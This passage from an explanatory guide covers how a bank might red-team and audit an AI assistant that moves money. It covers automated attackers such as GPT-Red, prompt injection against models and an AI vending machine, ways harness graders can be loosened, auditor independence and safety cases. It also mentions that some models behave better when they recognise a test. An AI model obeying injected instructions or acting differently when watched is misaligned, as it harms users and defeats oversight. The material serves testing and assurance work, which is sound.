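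The 90 per cent figure is still not a forecast for the bank. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some cases, information a fraudster might not have, such as a filter's confidence scores. They mostly tested defences one at a time, although combinations of filters failed too. None of the 12 defences was an ordinary software check, such as a rule making the transfer tool refuse payments from accounts the customer doesn't own.

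In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants succeeded in every scenario. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, so a bank that hires two testers for three weeks should not expect them to match hundreds of contestants. Still, the program missed weaknesses that people could find.

Another limitation affects automated and human testing alike: some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would.

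### Automated attackers that learn

Nasr and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against fixed lists than against automation, since programs carried out many of the successful attacks. Automation has since improved. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* described an automated attacker of the same name, which the company trained against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing failures, and the defenders for resisting and completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind.

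OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers in scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. Both tried to make an older model, GPT-5.1, follow instructions hidden in material it read. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals against the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the machine order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The bank's assistant has a similar weakness in principle, because it also reads text from strangers and can give away something of value.

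An early version of GPT-Red also found a new class of attack that worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1. Automated tools can therefore do more than repeat what people already know.

These results are compatible with the contest in which humans did better, because GPT-Red had extensive special training and the two comparisons used different models and scenarios. OpenAI also didn't state in its announcement how many tries GPT-Red and the humans had, and the number of tries can change a success rate a great deal. Together, the studies suggest that people no longer outperform programs on every task. They don't support replacing people altogether, and OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red.

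OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. That is an impressive improvement, but GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. The 0.05 per cent failure rate is also only just within the limit the bank set for its fraud ring.

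The bank cannot use GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps inside the company, but it can use the adaptive features now in open tools. Garak combines static and adaptive probes, and PyRIT supports attacks that continue over several messages. "We ran garak" could therefore describe a weak test or a fairly strong one. The bank should ask whether the attacks adapted, how many rounds they ran and which model wrote them.

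### How a scan acquires a legal label

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not guarantee that vendors with robust automated red teaming will be compliant, although Schmidt and Xu (2026) predict in *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone*, a short note for the research firm Gartner, that such vendors "will earn trust and stay compliant". A company could easily think the Act does guarantee this, because some harnesses label their results with the names of laws.

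Promptfoo offers ready-made sets of tests for the EU AI Act, the GDPR, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and several other frameworks. Unless the user limits the list, its reports include every framework it supports. One run on the bank's assistant could therefore produce a report with headings for European data protection law and the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, even if nobody at the bank had considered either. Garak has an option that groups results under the headings of a chosen list of risks, and changing the list changes the headings but adds no tests.

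The EU AI Act test set shows how loosely a test can be connected to a legal clause. According to Promptfoo's *EU AI Act*, the set focuses on Article 5, which bans certain practices, and Annex III, which lists sensitive areas of use. It does not cover Article 55, which contains the Act's explicit duty to carry out adversarial testing. Annex III only helps to determine which systems are high-risk, so a system cannot pass it. The requirements for high-risk systems are in other articles, including Articles 9 and 15.

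Article 5 bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. Promptfoo tests for this with three plugins that prompt the system about personal data and privacy. The results can show whether a chatbot reveals someone's address, but not whether a police force is scanning faces in a railway station. Promptfoo uses the same plugins to test for sorting people by biometric data and for high-risk biometric identification, so one set of results can appear under three legal headings.

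The tests suggested for essential services, which include credit scoring, cover leaks of personal data and an assistant that takes too much initiative. If the bank built its credit assistant, these tests would not check whether an applicant could manipulate a lending decision.

Promptfoo states that compliance also requires documentation, human oversight and other measures, and it tells users to adapt the biometric identification tests to their own system. A reader who sees only a green mark beside "EU AI Act" won't see those warnings. The bank should replace each legal heading with a sentence that explains what the test did and how the result relates to the clause. If nobody can write that sentence, the bank should remove the heading.

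### Signs of checkbox compliance

Checkbox compliance means producing the required document without fulfilling the purpose of the requirement. An outsider can often recognise it from the settings, the logs and the history of fixes. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it justifies asking questions but doesn't prove bad faith.

| Sign | Where it appears | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
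| Default settings | The settings file | A quick first look before a fuller test |
| Unchanged prompts | The logs of two or more runs | A fixed set that the company keeps for comparisons, alongside a new one |
| No findings | The report, and any errors in the log | A sound system after several rounds of repairs |
| Findings but no fixes | The same failures in one run after another | A minor risk that the company accepted and explained |
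| A compliance badge from a scan | Legal headings without any reasoning | A summary of more detailed work |

Default settings are the easiest sign to check. By default, Promptfoo writes five tests per plugin, in English, using GPT-5, a model from 2025. Five independent attempts without a success show only that the true attack success rate is probably below about 45 per cent. Promptfoo's strategies add more tests, but these are versions of the same five prompts. The English default also matters if the bank's customers write in other languages. Srivastava and colleagues describe a Chinese test set, JailBench, that exposed serious weaknesses English-centred sets had missed.

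Changing the default settings can make a test easier to pass. Promptfoo lets users give the grader instructions that override its normal criteria. This helps when, for example, an assistant is supposed to discuss investment funds and the grader keeps marking that as a failure. A company could also use these instructions to make the grader pass answers that should fail. In garak, users can raise the score at which an answer counts as a failure. An auditor should ask for the settings file and the reason for every change that makes the test easier.

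A test may report no findings because the attacks never reached the assistant. Promptfoo discards some attacks that exceed the user's limit on message length. Garak has an option to skip any probe it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt name could go unnoticed. The number of prompts in the log should match the number the bank planned to send, and a person should read some of the answers to make sure they aren't error messages.

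Unchanged prompts become less informative over time. If the bank keeps adjusting the assistant until it passes the same 10,000 prompts, the score will improve even if slightly different attacks still work. The bank should therefore keep one fixed set for comparisons and write a new set for each major release.

The history of fixes is the hardest part to fake, because a real testing programme leaves records of failures, disagreements about their severity, changes to the software and retests that sometimes fail. If a year of monthly reports has led to no changes to the assistant, the bank should check whether anyone has read them.

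### Planting flaws to test the harness

The bank can measure how much its harness misses by planting known flaws and counting how many the harness finds. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. Rahaman and colleagues did something similar when they built a flawed online shop to test security scanners used in the payment card industry.

Garak's developers already check one part of the process. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how they run graders on answers with known labels. They measure precision, the share of flagged answers that are real failures, and recall, the share of real failures that the grader flags. They then combine the two in a single score:

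F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Garak rates a grader as "good" if its F1 score is above 0.6 and no higher than 0.8. But a grader that never raises a false alarm and misses half of all failures scores 2 × (1 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.67, so it counts as good. For a company that wants to rely on a clean result, recall (the share of failures the grader catches) matters more than the combined score. According to Garak, not all its graders have been evaluated this way.

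Checking the grader alone does not show whether the attacks would have triggered a failure in the first place. Planted flaws test the whole process, from the attack library to the final report. The bank could do this in five steps:

1. Someone who doesn't operate the harness makes a separate copy of the assistant, with dummy accounts and no connection to real money.
2. That person plants 20 flaws of different kinds. In one, the transfer tool might fail to check who owns an account. In another, the assistant might reveal balances only in Dutch. A third might appear in only one conversation in 20.
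3. A tester triggers each flaw by hand to confirm that it works.
4. The operator, who doesn't know what the flaws are, runs the harness with exactly the settings used for the compliance report.
5. The person who planted the flaws counts how many the harness triggered, how many the grader flagged and how many reached the report.

The separate counts show what needs repair. Suppose the harness triggers 12 of the 20 flaws, the grader flags 9 and the report lists 8. The attacks missed eight flaws, the grader missed three and the report left out one, so the bank mainly needs better attacks. If the harness had triggered 19 flaws and the grader had flagged 8, new attacks would have helped little.

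The bank should also run the harness on a copy without planted flaws, because a harness that flags nearly everything would find most of the planted flaws but overwhelm its users with false alarms.

The share of planted flaws found gives a rough estimate of how many real ones remain:

estimated real flaws = real flaws found × planted flaws / planted flaws found

If the harness also found three real flaws, the estimate would be 3 × 20 / 8 = 7.5, which suggests that the harness missed four or five. The formula is useless if the harness finds no real flaws, because it then gives zero however bad the harness is. The bank can then use the miss rate directly. A harness that misses 60 per cent of planted flaws would also have about a 60 per cent chance of missing a single real one.

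If a harness finds 8 of 20 planted flaws, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent. Any such estimate assumes that the planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones, but they are often easier. A bank employee who wanted a good score could also plant only flaws that the harness already looks for. An outsider should therefore choose the planted flaws, include some based on real incidents, and replace them before each check.

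A high score shows that the harness can find flaws like the planted ones, but the bank still needs skilled testers to look for other kinds. If those testers work on the same flawed copy, the bank can compare what they missed with what the harness missed.

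## Who tests, and who checks the tester

A tester has to send prompts to the hypothetical bank's assistant, but an auditor can complete an audit without sending any. A bank that pays for only one of these services can easily believe it has bought both.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, acted as an auditor in May 2026 when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. That part relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review found a gap in Anthropic's argument, but determining whether the model was dangerous would have required tests.

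An auditor at the bank might find that the testers sent 3,000 of the planned 5,800 attacks, or that the grader passed answers it should have failed, but would probably not find that an instruction written in Dutch can trigger a transfer.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "third party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. By that definition, the bank's own internal audit department could qualify, although it would not count as independent under the EU Code.

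### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

When the bank asks its model supplier about testing, the supplier may send an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Certification to it is a process audit. Kim and colleagues use that term for audits that examine governance and quality management, and distinguish them from technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does.

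The auditor first reads the documents to see whether the company is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to check that staff follow the company's procedures. The auditor checks, for example, whether managers have approved an AI policy, whether the company assesses risks and effects on people, and whether it corrects the problems its internal audits find. The company must also list which of the standard's controls it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

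One of those controls covers verification and validation. It requires the company to define how it will check its AI systems, but lets it choose the method and the criteria. A supplier could probably satisfy the control by deciding to send its model 50 fixed prompts a year and then doing so. The auditor would look for a record of those prompts but would have no duty to try any others.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the certifiers. It supplements the general standard for bodies that certify management systems with requirements for AI work, including auditor competence. Under the general standard, a certifier may not also sell the client advice on its management system. The client may not display the certification mark in a way that suggests the certifier has approved a product, so a badge beside a model's name on a supplier's website does not mean the certifier has approved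 the model.

The bank should read the scope printed on the certificate, because the certificate may cover only one department or product line. It should also ask whether an accreditation body has checked the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

A good process may still make a good system more likely. Kim and colleagues think an assessment should cover both the process and the system. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. But they assumed, as is common, that better processes lead to better systems, and did not try to prove it.

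### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The EU's AI Office aims to develop all or part of a system that scores external evaluators of the most advanced AI models on qualification and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published its response to their comments on 21 October.

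Qualified evaluators should know the field of risk and be able to evaluate a model, and to be independent they should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked the Office to clarify the scoring and how it would judge financial and management independence. The Office describes the overall response as positive. It answered the questions and concerns at the workshop and in writing, but its answers are current views that may change.

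Financial independence is the hardest criterion to define, because companies pay the evaluators they hire. The EU is stricter with its own scientific panel, whose members may not work for any AI provider or have a contract with one. Applied to outside evaluators, that rule would exclude every firm that a provider pays. A score allows finer distinctions, for example between a firm that earns 5 per cent of its income from the developer and one that earns 60 per cent.

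If the Office adds the scores together, a developer's own excellent laboratory could outscore a competent outside one. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), issued in June, sought people with experience evaluating models or influential work on the subject. This was sensible, but some people advising on the scores probably work for organisations that will later receive them. The workshop did not cover experts the Commission itself appoints to evaluate a model.

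A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover evaluators who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for the event includes questions about who should grade these evaluators and how to count work they did under confidentiality agreements. The second question matters because evaluators may be unable to show anyone their best work. The call also covers cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators.

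New evaluators may start with automated tests, the easiest kind. In guidance for current and future evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) expects these to be among the first tests they run. A bank that hires a new firm for its independence could therefore pay that firm to run the same automated test harness the bank already has.

### Independence that exists only on a form

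The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written its own independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the 19-page standard leaves gaps that scientific journals closed long ago. One question in AEF-1 is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

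AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write medical guidelines. A member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations.

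One of Bak-Coleman's cases is less damaging than it first looks. A member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, yet the form recorded no simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in the same report. The staff member turned down the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A less careful evaluator could have completed the same form without disclosing the talks.

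The bank can improve its own form by asking broader questions:

| Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Do you work for the supplier? | In the past four years, have you worked for, advised or discussed a job with the supplier or a competitor? |
| Does the supplier own your company? | Does the supplier, a competitor or a major investor in either own part of your company or fund it? |
| Do you own shares in the supplier? | Do you, your partner or your close relatives own shares or options in the supplier or a competitor? |
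| Does your fee depend on the result? | What other work do you do for us or the supplier, and what work are you hoping to win? |

### When the company pays its own auditor

The best evidence on who should pay the tester comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. When the researchers had the measurements repeated, the figure was 59 per cent. Many auditors had simply written down a number just below the limit.

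For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much from repeating their measurements.

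The bank could make two changes at little cost. Its audit committee could choose the tester and pay a fixed fee, so that the product team could not pick a lenient one. A second tester could then repeat a random 5 per cent of the attacks.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City ran a large trial of outside AI audits under a loose rule. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, under which employers that use certain software to choose candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

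impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with this law, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

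Auditors must not have helped build or use the software, and they must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but either may pay them for the audit.

The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. This gap turned out to matter more than the previous one.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. Fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit, but nobody could tell how many of the others had broken the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software fell outside the law's definition. The researchers call this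 "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. A regulator who read only the published audits would get a much too favourable picture.

Enforcement did not make up for the loose definition. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and staff on the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' calls about such software.

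The audits also cover only what lawmakers thought they could measure. *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (National Academies, 2025) reports that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

Local Law 144 shows that strict rules for auditors achieve little if the company can decide whether it needs an audit. The bank could make the same mistake by letting the product team decide which changes to the assistant are "significant" enough for a retest. The law doesn't show how payment by employers affected the quality of the audits, because few employers published one and nobody repeated the calculations on a large scale.

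### Evidence of work that nobody did

Some firms face the more serious accusation of inventing the work. In March 2026 an anonymous Substack post accused Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of producing false evidence of tests and board meetings and of drafting auditors' conclusions for them. Delve denied this, saying that it supplies software and templates and that independent auditors write the final reports. An anonymous accusation is weak evidence, but the dispute shows how hard it can be for a customer to tell whether a completed template records something that happened.

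In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with fraud in audits behind more than 1,500 company filings. According to the Commission, staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay 14 million dollars in total and to stop auditing listed companies.

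The bank has an advantage over the investors who relied on those audits, because its own servers record every request the assistant receives. If a tester reports 5,800 attacks but the servers recorded only 900 requests from the test accounts, the bank can find the discrepancy in an afternoon. This check works only if the bank requires the tester to use named accounts and somebody compares the two figures.

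### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for checking the most advanced AI companies. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily, with conclusions mostly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point |
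| AAL-2 | Less, with more non-public information and a look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less still, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | So little that the auditor can rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |

The levels are useful even to a buyer who never commissions such an audit. Two auditors may both conclude that a supplier's safeguards work, but one may have checked the logs and interviewed engineers while the other only read a presentation. If each auditor stated the level of the audit, readers could see the difference. They would also learn that in early 2026 nobody could conduct an audit that ruled out serious deception by the company.

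Under the proposal, audit findings would expire when their main assumptions stopped being true. The bank could do this now by stating in each report that the conclusions expire when the supplier changes the model or the bank gives the assistant a new tool.

Brundage and colleagues want to keep auditors honest through standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit.

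Oversight also has limits. The accounting board supervised BF Borgers for the whole period of the alleged fraud, so even an overseer that can shut down a bad auditor may take years to do it.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. That could happen if a company treated an audit of a narrow set of risks as a defence against complaints about all the others.

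Many of the people who recommend more auditing also work for organisations that might supply it. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and a company that certifies AI systems co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is unusually open about such ties. Its experts ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, and the paper states that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The reviewers received that disclosure before they started and had to consider whether the method favoured such interests. The people who know most about testing usually earn their living from it, so disclosure and outside review are more realistic than excluding them.

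### Private certificates

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the certifying company among those authors' employers, launched in 2025. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Companies that want the certificate need a policy review and technical tests, including adversarial ones. The tests are repeated during the year. This makes AIUC-1 more relevant than a management system certificate to an assistant that moves money.

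The company also arranges insurance for the systems it certifies. Supporters argue that an insurer has a strong reason to demand good tests because it pays when a system fails, but it pays only up to the policy limit. If the limit is 1 million euros and a fraud costs the bank 4 million, the insurer bears a quarter of the loss. A certifier also earns more if more companies pass. Before relying on the certificate, the bank should ask for the test report behind it, including the number of attacks, whether they adapted and what failed.

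CREST, a nonprofit that began in Britain, accredits security testing companies and examines individual testers. The Bank of England worked with it on CBEST, a scheme for simulated attacks on financial firms. Accreditation for conventional penetration testing is good evidence that a company can attack the bank's servers and transfer tool, but weaker evidence that its staff can manipulate a language model. The bank should ask which service the accreditation covers and who will do the work, since a firm can name its most experienced testers in a bid and then assign trainees to the job.

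### What METR saw and could not publish

In the autumn of 2026, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, a leading AI company, to find out how much faster the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Although this was not adversarial testing, an outside red team with similar access would face the same problems.

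METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what is missing, which is much better than leaving the gaps unmarked.

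METR's access to the private version was still useful, because no outsider with only the public report could have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to a factor of two. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

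Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did so halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. An evaluator who works by invitation can do little more than report such a decision.

METR runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access, without which an evaluator cannot do this kind of work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Only a legal right of access would solve that problem.

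The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. Anthropic's right to redact did not let it rewrite METR's conclusions, but did limit how well METR could defend them in public. Companies also have a real interest in secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

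As a partial solution, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Someone outside the company could then check whether a redaction protects a secret or just hides something embarrassing.

### Independence, access and skill at the bank

The bank's choice is easier than METR's because the bank owns the parts of the assistant most likely to lose money. It can show an outside tester the transfer tool's source code under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and only the supplier's model has to stay closed.

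*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes what each level of access to a model allows. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, which is enough for ordinary red teaming. With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of the model's internal calculations, and so can search for a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. With white-box access, the tester sees everything. A tester can also run programs on the model without being able to copy it, which gives much of the same benefit with a lower risk of theft. The bank needs only black-box access for most of its plan and could ask the supplier for the results of the deeper tests.

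No single candidate is best at every job:

| Candidate | Main strength | Main weakness | Most suitable job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's security staff | Know the transfer tool and can start today | Colleagues built it and want to launch | Early tests and daily checks |
| The model supplier | Can see inside the model | Sells the model | Deep tests of the model's safeguards |
| A commercial red team | Has attacked many other systems | Wants the next contract | The main attack before launch |
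| Internal audit or an outside auditor | Has no stake in the launch date | May not know how to attack | Checking logs, planting flaws and approving the pass mark |

Skill should usually come first when the bank chooses a tester. Suppose an independent but inexperienced team finds two of ten planted flaws, while an expert team that hopes for more work finds eight but doesn't report two of them. The bank would still learn about six flaws from the experts. But this reasoning fails if the two unreported flaws would have stopped the launch, and those are the flaws a team with a conflict of interest has most reason to hide. The bank can reduce that risk by having the testers send each finding to the audit committee and the product team at the same time, before anyone has discussed how serious it is.

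## Recording the tests and answering the regulator

Two years after the launch, a supervisor may ask the hypothetical bank why it allowed its assistant to move money. By then the testers may work elsewhere, and the supplier may have replaced the model several times. The bank can only answer from its records, so it should write them for a reader who took no part in the testing.

### What to write down

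No AI law lists everything such a record should contain. The list below draws on the EU AI Act, the EU Code of Practice and the banking rules, with sample entries the bank might make.

| Part of the record | Example for the bank assistant |
|---|---|
| System version | Supplier's model of 3 March, bank's instructions version 17, transfer tool 2.4, input filter 1.1 |
| Scope and exclusions | Assistant, transfer tool and login; not the call centre, which has its own test in May |
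| Attacker assumptions | A fraud ring with programmers, 20 accounts and 100 tries |
| Method | Harness settings, attack templates, the experts' working days and the stopping rule |
| Raw results | Every prompt, answer, tool command and account balance, with times |
| Grader checks | Error rates on 400 answers that two people labelled by hand |
| Findings by severity | Each weakness, its cause, who rated it and why |
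| Fixes | What the bank changed, when and in which version |
| Retests | New attacks on each weakness, and a repeat of tests the assistant had passed |
| Remaining risk | What can still go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do |
| Acceptance | The manager who accepted the risk, the date and when the acceptance expires |

The version entry needs to include the bank's instructions to the assistant as well as the model's name, because editing those instructions can change its behaviour as much as a new model can.

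A summary cannot replace the raw results, even though they take up a lot of space. Suppose the bank discovers in June that its grader missed failures in Dutch. It can grade the answers from March again overnight if it kept them, but if it kept only the totals, it has to pay to run the tests again.

If a developer used a method less advanced than the state of the art, the method entry should also explain why that method was enough. According to the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

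The bank should keep each finding's first severity rating as well as its final one. A product manager may have good reasons to downgrade a finding from "critical" to "moderate" the day before launch, but a later reader should be able to see the change. The bank should also restrict access to the file, because someone could use a complete account of a successful attack to repeat it.

Some lawyers will object, with reason, that a candid record can be used against the company. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on its data breach to customers who were suing it. A signed page accepting a known weakness would be awkward evidence if a fraudster later exploited it, but a bank without records cannot show that it took care.

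### Changes that call for new tests

Test results describe one version of a system. Under the EU Code, developers should update their risk assessments when, for example, they train a model further, give it new tools or learn of a serious incident. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes similar commitments by OpenAI, which must revise a model's report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

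The bank could agree on its own list before anyone proposes a change:

| Change | Smallest sensible response |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Full automated run, every attack that worked before, and several days of expert testing |
| New tool or wider permissions | Expert attack on the tool and each path to it |
| Higher transfer limit | New estimate of the attacker's budget, then tests to match |
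| New source of text, such as customers' emails | Attacks hidden in that source |
| Edited instructions or filter | Automated run, plus expert testing if the edit concerns transfers or identity |
| Newly published attack | A trial of that attack within days |
| Incident or near miss | A reproduction of the incident, then variations on it |

The transfer limit is easy to overlook because raising it doesn't change the model. But if the limit rose from 1,000 to 10,000 euros, each successful fraud could bring in ten times as much, and a ring that used to give up after 100 tries might make 1,000. At a success rate of 0.05 per cent per try, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise from about 5 per cent to 39 per cent, so the old tests would no longer support the launch decision.

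Incidents are a good source of new tests. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI built adversarial evaluations from incidents it had seen in deployment, because tests are more useful when they resemble real tasks in setting and length. The company had also found that its model retained instructions less reliably over long sessions. The bank's testers will miss a flaw that appears after fifty messages if they never go beyond five.

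A full expert test after every edit is impractical, so small changes will normally get only an automated test. But twenty small edits can together change the assistant substantially. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the last one that experts tested, as well as with the previous week's.

### The safety case

Even a complete set of test results needs an explanation of why the results are good enough. Engineers in other industries provide that explanation in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

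A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The bank's main claim might be that a fraud ring with 100 tries has less than a 5 per cent chance of moving money to an account the customer did not choose. It could rest on three others:

1. Attackers can make the model request a false transfer in at most 1 per cent of attempts. The evidence is the automated runs and the experts' report.
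2. The transfer tool blocks at least 99 in 100 false requests. The evidence is a review of its code and direct attacks on it.
3. An attacker who controls the model's request is no better than anyone else at finding one that the tool lets through.

If all three are true, each try has at most a 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 chance of succeeding, and 100 tries give the ring at most about a 1 per cent chance. If the third is false, the ring might learn which requests the tool lets through and have the model send one. The tool would then block none of the ring's requests, and the ring's chance would rise to 63 per cent. Separate tests of the model and the tool provide no evidence for the third claim, and without the written argument the bank might not notice that it is relying on that claim.

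The bank has to reopen the case when one of its assumptions, such as the version of the model, stops being true.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, introduced safety cases at the company. OpenAI now also requires a review before its staff start using a research model and another before the model is released. The early review is sensible because a model can do harm long before customers can use it.

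A safety case can become a formality too. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe, and they left unresolved about 40 per cent of the hazards they had identified.

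The company that wants to launch usually writes the case for launching, so it tends to collect evidence for the answer it prefers. The bank could pay one of its testers to spend two days writing the best argument against launching, and give both documents to the person who decides.

### How the EU reviews a developer's records

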